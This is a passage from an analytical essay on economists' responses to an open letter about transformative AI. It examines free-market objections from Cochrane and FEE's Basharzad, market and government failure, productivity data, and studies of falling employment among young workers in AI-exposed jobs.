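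The best answer to Smith is that officials already make such choices. A public hospital will buy some kind of AI, so it might as well consider whether nurses can work with it. Acemoglu and colleagues also point to a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records. Only about 10% of hospitals had them at the time, and nearly all did within a decade. This shows that a government can quickly change, on a large scale, which technology people use, but not that the government chose well. The economists offer no evidence that the records made nurses' or doctors' skills more valuable.

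Smith thinks Acemoglu's record is a reason for doubt. He says many later studies contradicted Acemoglu's finding that companies that buy robots hire fewer workers. Acemoglu told Cowen that twenty or thirty other papers support his view that automation reduces labour's share of income. They may both be right, since a company that buys robots can grow enough to hire more people while paying them a smaller share of what it earns. But the disagreement matters for steering, because an official who wants more jobs and one who wants a higher labour share could reach opposite decisions about the same robot.

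### Steam, nuclear power and the state

Henderson and Cochrane object to steering on principle, because they interpret it as a call for state control. Cochrane was glad that no policymaker had decided to steer the steam engine. He wrote in the post that Axios quoted, "The ones who 'steered' nuclear power destroyed it."

Governments did play a part in developing both steam and nuclear power. The British Parliament extended Watt's steam engine patent in 1775, which kept competitors from using his design until 1800, and governments paid for much of the early development of nuclear power. Cochrane could fairly say that the patent extension is, for that reason, just the sort of steering he fears.

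He gave his reasons at more length on the Cato Institute podcast. When someone proposes to steer a technology so that it "benefits society", he asks whether people spending their own money will decide what the benefit is, or a bureaucracy that a political movement can capture. He thinks governments mostly slow technologies down to protect somebody, usually somebody with political power. His examples include European resistance to genetically modified food and the protection of taxi drivers from Uber.

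Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson themselves discuss the taxi example, which is a hard case for them. Ride-hailing apps made a driver's knowledge of the streets almost worthless, and American drivers' earnings fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. The apps are not pro-worker by the economists' definition. But passengers gained, and so did many people who could now work as drivers. An official who used the definition to set policy might well have sided with the taxi companies. The economists don't recommend that, and their proposal to loosen licensing rules would make it harder for professions to keep newcomers out. Existing workers could more easily use the economists' proposals on worker voice and ownership of expertise against competitors.

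Bourne suggested the government's advance purchase orders for mRNA vaccines as an exception to Cochrane's rule. Cochrane agreed that this was "a great one" and added that governments had done a good job on some basic research. Those are large exceptions, and buying useful products and funding research are two of the main things that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want the government to do with AI.

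## FEE's argument for doing nothing about AI

Mani Basharzad, who called the coalition "unlikely" in an article for FEE, opposes any government action on AI, not just steering, until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. He is a research associate at the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a British free-market think tank, and a fellow at the London School of Economics. FEE, which has promoted free-market ideas in America since Leonard Read founded it in 1946, published the article on 12 August 2026, a month after the letter.

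His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The letter makes extraordinary claims, which require extraordinary evidence, and the evidence is thin.
2. If the claims were right, their effects should already be visible in figures on jobs and productivity, and they aren't.
3. Nobody has shown a market failure in AI that demands regulation now.
4. Government failures cause many of today's economic problems, and a rush to regulate AI may prove more dangerous than AI.
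5. When economists overwhelmingly agree that governments must act, they should become more sceptical.
6. So governments should do nothing about AI until widespread harm is clear.

The claim about jobs and productivity depends mostly on American data. On the day the article appeared, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) also reported no economy-wide displacement, though it found a growing shortfall among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI.

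### The letter as FEE quotes it

Basharzad puts the letter's three points in quotation marks, but much of the quoted wording isn't in the letter. AP had accurately reprinted the first two points and Forbes all three, so a correct version was easy to find.

| The letter | Basharzad's quotation | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "over the next 10 years" | "over the next decade" | None |
| "could bring risks, including large-scale job displacement" | "bringing both large-scale job displacement" | Displacement becomes a sure result of the transformation |
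| "major gains in living standards" | "significant improvements in living standards" | Slight |
| "understand the economics of transformative AI" | Left out | The call for research disappears |
| "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society" | "ensure AI benefits society" | Steering and the aim of complementing people disappear |

This looks careless rather than hostile, since later in the article he quotes "major gains in living standards" correctly and points out that the letter's predictions are hedged. The word "ensure" may come from the press release, where the Stanford Digital Economy Lab used it to describe the statement's aims.

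Still, the changes to the third point affect his argument. The letter doesn't contain the words "regulate" or "government". Without the call to understand AI, the only thing left to "act now" on is building incentives, guardrails and institutions, which he takes to mean immediate regulation. His complaints about evidence don't depend on that reading, but he relies on it when he asks what the market failure is, warns that regulation may be worse than AI, and finds a consensus that governments must act.

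The reading has some basis. "Guardrails" suggests rules, the signatories address policymakers among other groups, and Acemoglu spoke in the release of an "urgent need to redirect AI". But *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* points out that many signatories might reply that the letter calls for action *to understand*. Doing nothing about AI would then mean not studying it, which Basharzad never recommends.

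The omissions also weaken his own case. He leaves out steering, which is the other critics' main target, and the wish for AI to complement humans, which is the closest the signatories come to saying what is wrong with the market.

### How extraordinary is "could"?

The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, is a loose version of Bayes' rule. The more confident a claimant wants people to be in a claim, the more evidence it needs.

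Suppose a reader starts out giving a 1% chance to an economic transformation bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Raising her estimate to 90% would take evidence that is about 890 times as likely to appear if the transformation is coming as if it isn't. Evidence only 11 times as likely would raise it to 10%, which is enough to justify saying that the transformation "could" happen.

Basharzad complains that the predictions are extraordinary and that "could" qualifies every one of them, but that qualification makes them easier to support. He would have done better to criticize the "must" in point 3. A 10% chance of an upheaval justifies some preparations and not others, depending on their cost, and the signatories don't name any preparations.

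He is right that the letter offers little evidence. In fact it offers none, so someone who read only the letter would have just the signatories' names by which to judge its claims.

### Where is the market failure?

A market failure occurs when free exchange produces a worse result than could be achieved. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river, because neither the factory nor its customers pay for the harm to people downstream.

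On the Cato Institute's podcast, Cochrane made a similar demand. He said that economics presumes that markets work, and that anyone who wants to regulate should document a market failure, show how the regulation could fix it, and think about how regulation itself might fail. He was "a little embarrassed" for the economists who had signed without doing any of this.

Job displacement isn't in itself a market failure. When power looms made cloth cheap, skilled hand weavers lost income, but everyone who bought cloth gained. People may want to help the weavers out of fairness, or because no private insurer would have covered them against the loom, without having to show that the cloth market had failed. The letter's main warning could therefore come true without meeting Basharzad's condition for intervention.

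He asks his question as if nobody had tried to answer it. Economists and commentators have in fact suggested several candidates.

One involves training. Fortune (2026) applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that people learn by doing and that what they learn spreads beyond the company that employs them. Suppose an employer spends £10,000 training a junior accountant, who then produces £16,000 more over the next few years. If there is an even chance that she'll take her skills to a competitor, the employer can expect only £8,000 back. It buys software instead, and the £6,000 net gain from training her is lost.

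In theory she could solve this by accepting lower pay while she learns, as the economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s. A high minimum wage can prevent that. So a policy that Basharzad already dislikes may help cause the market failure that best fits entry-level jobs.

Taxes are a second candidate, though an odd one, because a tax code that favours machines over workers is the government's own work. Doing nothing would leave that bias in place. *Did the Canaries Just Die?*, from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, recommended tax policies to reduce it, along with training and more timely data.

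The largest candidate for a market failure has little to do with jobs. If an AI company causes a catastrophe, its owners can lose only what they have, and everyone else bears the remaining cost, so the company has too little reason to spend money on safety. In his newsletter Faster, Please!, the strongly pro-technology writer James Pethokoukis described research in which a rational society would give up over 90% of its consumption to prevent extinction from AI, even if people weren't especially averse to risk. The research put spending on AI safety at $50 million in 2020. Pethokoukis called the gap between the two a market failure of "possibly civilization-ending proportions", though spending has surely grown since 2020.

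Cochrane's question about what could be holding back research on AI also has a plausible answer, which is that companies own much of the data and gain little by publishing it. In January the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) admitted that the evidence didn't yet clearly answer many of the most important policy questions. The government had set up an AI and Future of Work Unit partly to get better access to data.

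None of these would satisfy Cochrane as it stands. Describing how each failure could arise is much easier than measuring it, and each calls for a different remedy. Basharzad's complaint that the signatories didn't name a market failure is fair, but it doesn't show that none exists.

### Government failure

He asks for less evidence of government failure, which is when a policy leaves people worse off than no policy would have. His main example is youth unemployment in Britain, where he writes that more than a million people aged 16 to 24 are not in education, employment or training (NEET). He thinks British policy explains this far better than AI does.

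The total was correct when he wrote. BBC's *What does Neet stand for* gave more than one million for January to March 2026, a level last seen in 2011. The number has since fallen. Healthcare Management's *Almost 1m young people not in education, employment or training, ONS reveals* gave 981,000 for April to June, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS)'s *Young people not in education, employment or training (NEET), UK* (2026) gave 959,000 for July to September, or 12.7% of the age group. The ONS advises caution about short-term changes because the samples are small. Over a full year, the number rose by 17,000.

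Basharzad blames higher employer National Insurance (a payroll tax), large increases in the minimum wage, and more generous long-term sickness benefits. He doesn't estimate the effect of any of them.

The payroll tax is a weak explanation for the fall in hiring among the youngest people in the group, since employers generally pay no National Insurance on the wages of workers under 21. For a 22-year-old earning £24,000, the April 2025 changes raised the employer's annual bill from about £2,060 to £2,850, before any relief for small employers. That increase could well deter a café owner from hiring. But according to the UK government's *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK*, hiring began to shrink in late 2022, when the surge after the pandemic faded, more than two years before the tax went up.

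The ONS counted 596,000 of the 959,000 young people who are NEET as economically inactive, meaning that they hadn't recently looked for a job or couldn't start one soon. Higher hiring costs affect them only indirectly. Sickness benefits could matter more. Healthcare Management cites an analysis by the charity the Health Foundation, in which nearly half of young people who are NEET reported a health condition that limits their ability to work. This supports Basharzad if benefits discourage people from working, but not if more young people have become ill.

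The weak market for beginners isn't peculiar to Britain either. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that the junior share of new hires has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. A British payroll tax can't explain what happened in Canada. But the common cause need not be AI. The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million hires in the same four countries, and Fortune (2026) reported that they blame remote work more than AI. (Beginners may be harder to train from a distance.)

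British policy has probably made things worse for some young people. But even if it explained everything, that would be weak evidence about the effects of much more powerful AI in the 2030s, which are the letter's subject.

Basharzad's historical comparison is weaker. He quotes a passage on the life of Henry Hazlitt, a journalist who helped found FEE. The passage says a young man could easily find a job in America before Franklin Roosevelt's labour reforms, with no minimum wage and no rules on hiring and firing. Yet American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, before most of those reforms became law.

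Cochrane made a better version of the argument. He told the Cato Institute that rules against firing do more damage when the labour market is in turmoil. Companies that can't easily dismiss people hesitate to hire, which hurts anyone who has just lost a job to AI. He also criticised an executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that asked officials to consider subsidised employment and worker-owned companies as responses to AI, calling these "the same old answers in search of a new question".

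He also expected government approval of AI models to fail because chatbots are a means of communication, and he thinks governments given advance control over communication tend to censor it. He predicted that the first thing an American regulator would ask a new model is who really won the 2020 election.

### Entry-level jobs at companies that use AI

Basharzad also offers evidence that AI is good for beginners. He cites the economist Valentin Boboc as saying that entry-level jobs are growing fastest at companies that adopt AI aggressively. He doesn't mention that Boboc is a colleague. The IEA staff page *Valentin Boboc* lists him as a senior economist at the institute.

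The claim probably comes from *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), an American study published six weeks earlier. The study matched the AI spending of 21,559 companies with employment records built from online professional profiles. The three researchers work for Ramp, which handles corporate payments, and Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data.

The study counted a company as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. It classed the third of adopters with the highest spending per employee as high-intensity. It compared each adopter with companies in the same spending group that would adopt AI later but hadn't yet. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at high-intensity companies was 10.2% higher than at the comparison companies, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. The lighter users showed no detectable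 change.

That broadly supports Boboc, though "aggressively" is an overstatement. According to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*, high-intensity companies spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month on AI, less than the price of two ordinary chatbot subscriptions. The study covered only white-collar workers, and almost all the gains came from technology companies.

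It is also hard to know whether AI caused the companies' growth. Kharazian and colleagues found that adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing before they bought any AI. Comparing them with later adopters removes some of that difference, but it doesn't rule out that a company bought AI because it was about to expand. And a company that wins customers from its rivals adds jobs while the rivals cut theirs.

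Basharzad reports only the favourable result, but other researchers found nearly the opposite. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI compared with those that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that changes at individual companies were unrelated to whether the company encouraged its staff to use AI.

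He had a better case when he dismissed a survey in which four in ten employers thought entry-level roles could disappear within five years, because those employers were making a prediction. Two weeks later, The Spectator's *Is AI really taking young people's jobs?* (2026) reported a Lancaster University survey of 1,000 business leaders, which found that a third of companies had already reduced their entry-level jobs. But companies can cut such jobs for many reasons. The UK government found some of the biggest falls in hiring in roles where AI had improved, though employers were also hiring fewer experienced people for those roles.

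### Ricardo and Hayek

Basharzad mentions David Ricardo to show that even champions of free markets have feared new technology. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he wrote that replacing labour with machines was often "very injurious" to workers. The quotation is accurate, but Ricardo changed his mind because of an argument. He had previously believed that machinery benefited everybody, apart from some inconvenience while people changed jobs.

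He imagined a capitalist who pays workers £13,000 a year to produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, which leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. The workers still produce £15,000 worth of goods, but half of that is the machine and only £7,500 is food and other necessities. After the capitalist takes his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for next year's wages. He is as rich as before but can employ fewer than half as many people.

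Ricardo didn't conclude that the state should hold machines back. He thought that if it did, capital would move abroad and workers would lose even more. Cochrane says much the same about AI and China. Ricardo also explained that he had assumed a sudden invention for the sake of argument, and that in practice machinery arrived gradually and owners mostly paid for it out of new savings.

He supports Basharzad on policy, but he was calm because he thought change was slow, while the signatories warn of a transformation on a "vastly shorter time frame". Even the slower change of the Industrial Revolution was hard on workers. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Cochrane conceded on the Cato podcast that skilled weavers lost wages, though he stressed that textile jobs increased dramatically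 and clothes became cheap.

The appeal to Friedrich Hayek has a different problem. FEE's article says he warned in his Nobel Prize lecture that students of social science "must fear popular approval", a phrase he took from the economist Alfred Marshall. Hayek quoted it in his speech at the Nobel banquet in December 1974, the day before the lecture. He worried that the prize gave one person an authority that no economist should have, especially over politicians, journalists and the public, and he suggested making laureates swear never to speak publicly beyond their competence.

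Marshall's line is about popularity, not agreement among economists. It partly applies, since Basharzad says the letter reflects a wider public anxiety. But if agreement among economists were a reason for doubt, he would have to become more sceptical of free trade, which economists have overwhelmingly supported for generations.

The rest of the speech would have served him better, since the laureates who signed the letter were partly speaking outside their own field.

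### The case without its weak parts

FEE's core argument is a rule about the burden of proof. Anyone who proposes a new restriction on AI should say which market failure it addresses, show that it would help, and count the harm it might do. Until then, existing law applies. This rule doesn't depend on what FEE says about Boboc, Hazlitt, Marshall or the million young people in Britain. McAfee suggested in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that existing incentives, guardrails and institutions might be enough, and that some new interventions would be bad ideas. He cited the 2023 call for a pause and wondered how many of its signatories still thought a pause would have been wise.

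Basharzad's closing warning, that regulations written for what might happen can stifle innovation and protect incumbents from new competitors, fits this rule. It is a serious objection to a letter that asks for guardrails without describing them. People who expect AI to be enormously powerful can also accept this argument, as Cochrane more or less does when he compares AI to the steam engine.

A rule like this would allow more government action than the title "We Need to Do Nothing About AI" suggests. It would allow public funding for research, since research restricts nobody. It would also allow taxing labour and software equally, which Basharzad might welcome as fixing a government failure. Requiring approval before a model's release would be much harder to justify. Supporters could name catastrophic risk as the market failure, but they would still have to show that testing reduces the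 risk enough to outweigh the censorship Cochrane fears and the cost to start-ups.

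## What the jobs and productivity figures show

Cochrane told the Cato Institute that "you see AI everywhere except in the productivity statistics and the labor force statistics". He was adapting a joke about computers that the economist Robert Solow made in 1987. FEE made Cochrane's version its first objection to the letter.

He was nearly right about the national totals in July 2026, and five months later they still show no clear effect of AI. But by that July, researchers using payroll records had been reporting for almost a year that employment was falling among young people in jobs exposed to AI. Economists still disagree about how much of that fall AI has caused.

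### Productivity

The latest official figure for growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) was poor when the letter came out. On 4 June, Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had cut its estimate of first-quarter growth from an annual rate of 0.8% to 0.3%.

One quarter is weak evidence, though. The rate had been 5.2% six months earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and growth has since recovered. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter while hours worked hardly changed. Productivity grew 2.1% over the full year, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

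In the latest year, America's productivity grew at about its average rate since the end of 2019, 2.2% a year, even though far more workplaces were using AI than before. That average is higher than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but ChatGPT didn't exist for almost the first three years of the later period.

Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the gains from AI are arriving. He had predicted that productivity growth would average 1.8% a year in the 2020s, a rise of more than 60% in the growth rate, according to Geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. He also warned that the figures might dip at first, because companies have to spend time and money reorganising before they benefit from a general-purpose technology. He now says on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's website that the economy is entering a "harvest phase". His forecast looks accurate so far,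 but it would be just as accurate if something other than AI had caused the growth.

CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers a more ordinary explanation. Companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound, and have since let the surplus shrink. That raises output per hour with or without AI. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, put productivity growth over the year to mid-2026 at about 2%, only slightly above the 2004–2019 trend.

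A moderate effect would be hard to see in these figures anyway. The BLS calculates output per hour from separate estimates of spending, prices and hours, and it revises them. In March it lowered its figures for hours worked in six past quarters, which helped raise average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year. A new industrial revolution in full swing would show up even in a series this noisy, but an effect of the size Cowen expects could go unnoticed for several years.

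One number in the November release does look like what automation would produce. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the share was falling long before chatbots, so the drop can't show what AI has added. The figures that Acemoglu and Cowen argued about also measure the share differently from the bureau's.

### Jobs as a whole

Cochrane's main evidence on jobs was an unemployment rate of 4.1%. Noah Smith looked at employment rates, the share of people in a group who have a job. He wrote on Noahpinion in July that the rates for people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT, as was the rate for young college graduates, the group people most expect AI to hurt.

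Those rates are good evidence against mass joblessness, but they can miss displacement because they count any job.

The newest monthly figures show that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4%, its lowest since January 2025.

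These figures are weak evidence for either side. Hotels, restaurants and bars lost more than 26,000 jobs, but few of them are replacing staff with language models. Unemployment fell while 178,000 people left the workforce, so the drop is not a sign of a healthy job market. Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* reports that the payroll company ADP, which does its own count, found a gain of 76,000 jobs for the same month. It also reports that layoffs across the economy fell to 1.6 million in October, the lowest since mid-2024.

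The Los Angeles Times identified only one effect of AI in the November figures, a boost to blue-collar hiring from AI investment. Factories added 13,000 jobs that month, and construction companies added 8,000.

National totals can also stay healthy while one part of the economy loses millions of jobs. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) gives the example of American manufacturing, which had 3 million fewer jobs in 2006 than in 2000, a fall of 18%. Yet unemployment averaged 4.6% in 2006, and the country had millions more jobs overall than before the 2001 recession. Most people would call the factory job losses large-scale displacement, so a low unemployment rate doesn't refute the letter's warning about displacement.

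White-collar work may be going the same way. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by Gina Raimondo, one of the letter's signatories. The researchers estimate that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million.

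White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The remainder of the 1.5 million missing jobs are ones that would exist if white-collar employment had followed its trend, so the estimate depends heavily on that trend. If annual white-collar job growth would have been 0.3 percentage points lower after 2019 for some other reason, such as retirements, the trend line would end about 700,000 jobs lower, which would remove nearly half of the shortfall.

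The size of the gap also depends on which industries are included. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Levanon, had earlier found a gap twice as large in finance, information, and professional and business services.

The timing suggests that AI doesn't explain the whole gap. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in these core white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, which was too soon for companies to have reorganised around it. The November report also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Still, output in these sectors kept growing while their workforce shrank by 1.9%. AI could help explain that, but so could companies doing without workers they had never needed.

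### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence against Cochrane comes from Brynjolfsson's work with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), whose findings were in circulation in July, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to their peers in less exposed ones, after allowing for changes at each employer. Experienced workers showed no such decline.

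When Bourne raised this finding on the podcast, Cochrane called it "some anecdotal evidence", said that graduates' job prospects come and go in waves, and suggested that a degree in communications and gender studies was poor preparation for any workplace. But the finding is not anecdotal, because it comes from the payroll records of millions of people. Nor does the choice of degree seem to explain it, since software developers, who presumably took more technical degrees, are among the young workers whose employment has fallen most. His point about waves is better, because the gap between the two kinds of occupation also fluctuated before ChatGPT.

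Brynjolfsson's dashboard, launched in June, updates the findings every month with ADP's records from 25,000 companies. It is the source of the often-repeated figure that young people's employment in exposed jobs is shrinking by more than 4% a year. Fortune (2026) reported that the decline has been that fast since April 2024, up from 2.8% in the period before.

For workers of all ages, employment in highly exposed occupations has barely changed. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reported that it was 0.2% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson then reported a 0.1% rise for July.

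In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data to June. They followed a fixed set of companies that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups using GPT-4's estimates of how far language models could take over each task. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown 10% in the other three. The researchers say that young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start).

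The number of these jobs fell by 11%, and the rest of the 19% gap comes from growth elsewhere. The 16% in the earlier version measured something different, so it can't be compared with the 19%. On the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

The group is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the dashboard's sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed sets of occupations. An 11% fall among about 4% of workers amounts to less than half a percent of all jobs over three and a half years. That is too small to notice in the unemployment rate, so Cochrane's and Brynjolfsson's numbers can both be correct.

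Most of the change has come through hiring. Suppose a software company has ten junior programmers, and three leave every year for better jobs. If it now hires one replacement instead of three, it has eight juniors a year later and has laid nobody off. The two people it didn't hire may find other work, stay at university or keep looking, but they don't appear in the layoff figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed jobs had become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, but companies were hiring fewer of them. They also mention suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

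One result bears directly on the letter's wish for AI that complements people. The researchers used data from Anthropic on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work on them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing tasks over was common. It didn't fall in the same way where people mostly collaborated with Claude, and older workers in those occupations made small gains. Supporters of steering AI would expect this pattern, but it doesn't show that anyone could have got people to collaborate with Claude on the tasks they handed over.

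The researchers say plainly that they have described a pattern and have not shown that AI caused the decline. Education is the biggest problem for attributing it to AI. In their main comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap shrank to 9 points when they controlled for the share of workers in each occupation who had been to college. It was 8 points when they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. In a second sample, of companies observed only since 2021, controlling for education alone cut the gap from 19 points to 6.

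Something other than AI may therefore have hurt young graduates. But AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education would remove part of the effect the researchers are looking for. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports the AI explanation.

The sample is also unrepresentative of America because it has too many large companies and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. A general slowdown in hiring could also hit exposed occupations harder. More of these occupations require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on hiring in those years.

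*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, provides some evidence from government records. It found that hiring of young workers dropped abruptly compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries when ChatGPT was released. Monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025, but not the rapid fall in hiring at the most exposed companies.

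An abrupt drop when ChatGPT was released is hard to attribute to AI, though, since hardly any employers were using it yet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply their broadest controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier ones probably had other causes. If so, AI may be prolonging a decline it did not start. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

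According to the dashboard's October update, young men's employment fell over the past year by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed, as one would expect if AI were responsible. But young women's employment fell in both groups, by 5.4% and 3.6%. Something besides AI must be reducing the number of young women in the least exposed jobs, and it may be affecting the most exposed ones too.

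### Companies that adopt AI

Smith cited a recent study which found that companies that adopt AI hire more than others in the same industry. He didn't name it, but it is probably the one by Kharazian and colleagues, who thank him in their acknowledgements. Their study is also the likely source of FEE's claim about entry-level jobs. In it, the companies that spent the most on AI added staff in fields including engineering and customer service, two of the fields in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found declining employment among young workers.

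The two studies measure different things, so both results can be correct. In a reply on X reported by Fortune, Brynjolfsson wrote that companies with AI "may grow by gaining market share from non-adopters". Suppose two accounting firms each have 100 junior staff. One adopts AI, wins clients from the other and grows to 110, while the other shrinks to 80. A researcher who compared the two firms would conclude that AI creates jobs, but the firms together employ ten fewer people than before.

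Growing companies are also more likely to buy AI, which may be why Kharazian and colleagues found an even bigger advantage over companies that had never adopted it. In a later study, the payroll company Gusto examined 2,262 small businesses and found that AI users' headcount grew about 7% more than non-users' in the first year, according to Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026). This study has the same problem, because a shop owner who plans to expand is probably more willing to try new software than one who is thinking of closing.

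Payroll records miss freelancers, who may have lost work earlier than employees did. Kharazian and colleagues describe a separate study by one of them, Ryan Stevens, of companies that had spent heavily on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. These companies later adopted AI more intensively and cut their spending on freelancers. For each dollar they cut, they spent only about three cents more on AI. These cuts don't count as layoffs, and the companies' number of employees could have grown throughout.

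According to Faster, Please!, Humlum and Vestergaard tracked 25,000 workers in Denmark and found that chatbots had virtually no effect on pay, hours or employment. Their data come from late 2023 and early 2024, so the study is good evidence about the first generation of chatbots but offers little evidence about the AI that companies were buying in 2026.

### Five measures of exposure

Much of this research depends on a score for how far AI could do, or is already doing, the tasks in a job. A week before the letter came out, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued that the scores don't agree. As Lichtenberg reported, he compared five:

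- records of how workers use Claude
- records of how workers use Microsoft's Copilot
- human experts' judgements of which skills AI could replace
- ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness for each task
- mentions of AI skills in job advertisements

Slok found that the last three measures are systematically higher than the usage records because they leave out whether companies are adopting AI or would find it worth the cost. The five measures differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, whose jobs forecasters often predict will disappear.

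AI can be capable of far more tasks than people use it for. Kharazian and colleagues cite research on Claude in which AI could in theory do 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but people used it to a meaningful extent for only 33%. Exposure scores can also differ for an occupation widely considered exposed. Computer programmers are in the 99th percentile on one index and the 88th on another.

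Slok's criticism weakens claims about particular occupations more than it weakens the findings about young workers, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results using GPT-4's ratings, Claude usage and several other scores. But these scores tend to rate keyboard work as highly exposed to AI, so if junior office jobs slumped for another reason, the slump would look like an effect of AI on nearly all of the scores.

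### The next ten years

FEE assumes that if the letter were right, jobs and productivity figures would already show it. But the signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, so the letter could be right even if those figures showed little disruption in the year it was written.

Early productivity figures can mislead, as they did when Solow made his joke about computers. American productivity growth was faster from the mid-1990s until about 2004, and many economists give computers much of the credit. Someone who concluded from the 1987 statistics that computers didn't matter economically would have been wrong, but would have had to wait almost a decade to find out. But people could cite the same delay to defend a technology that never turns out to be useful.

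The employment figures also lag behind the technology. The payroll data in the August paper end in June 2026, and most of the hiring decisions behind them were responses to models from 2025 or earlier. AI abilities improved very quickly during 2026, and by September this had changed the minds of some of the mathematicians who signed the Royal Society letter. Employers have had little time to react, so even the November jobs report can't show much of their response.

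Extending the current trend would not produce the signatories' forecast either. If young people's employment in exposed jobs kept falling by 4% a year for a decade, it would end up a third lower, which would be terrible for people starting out in those occupations. But young workers in exposed jobs are about 4% of the sample, so the loss would be less than 1.5% of all jobs. The decline would have to speed up a great deal or spread to older workers to cause displacement on the scale that the letter's comparison with the Industrial Revolution suggests.

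So far, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports only "muted evidence" that similar patterns extend to workers up to age 34. A clear decline in employment among people in their forties, or a rise in layoffs in jobs exposed to AI, would support the letter much more strongly than another bad year for new graduates.

The figures do help show how quickly companies turn new AI abilities into fewer jobs, and so far companies have been slow to do so. AI could do a large share of the tasks in many office jobs well before mid-2026, yet total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown 4% since ChatGPT's release, against 6% for all occupations. That is a reason to doubt predictions that mass job losses will follow within months of a new model. It is less reassuring about 2036, particularly if future AI systems can do whole jobs and companies no longer have to reorganise work around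 them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say in *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the August paper, that they don't know whether the patterns will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

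## Whether to act before the harm is visible

Governments have to choose a policy without knowing which of those three it will be. Korinek argues that waiting for certainty means acting too late. His argument assumes that AI will change the economy within a few years and that institutions take longer than that to build. Agrawal made a similar point in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release, saying people must not wait "for the full transformation to arrive".

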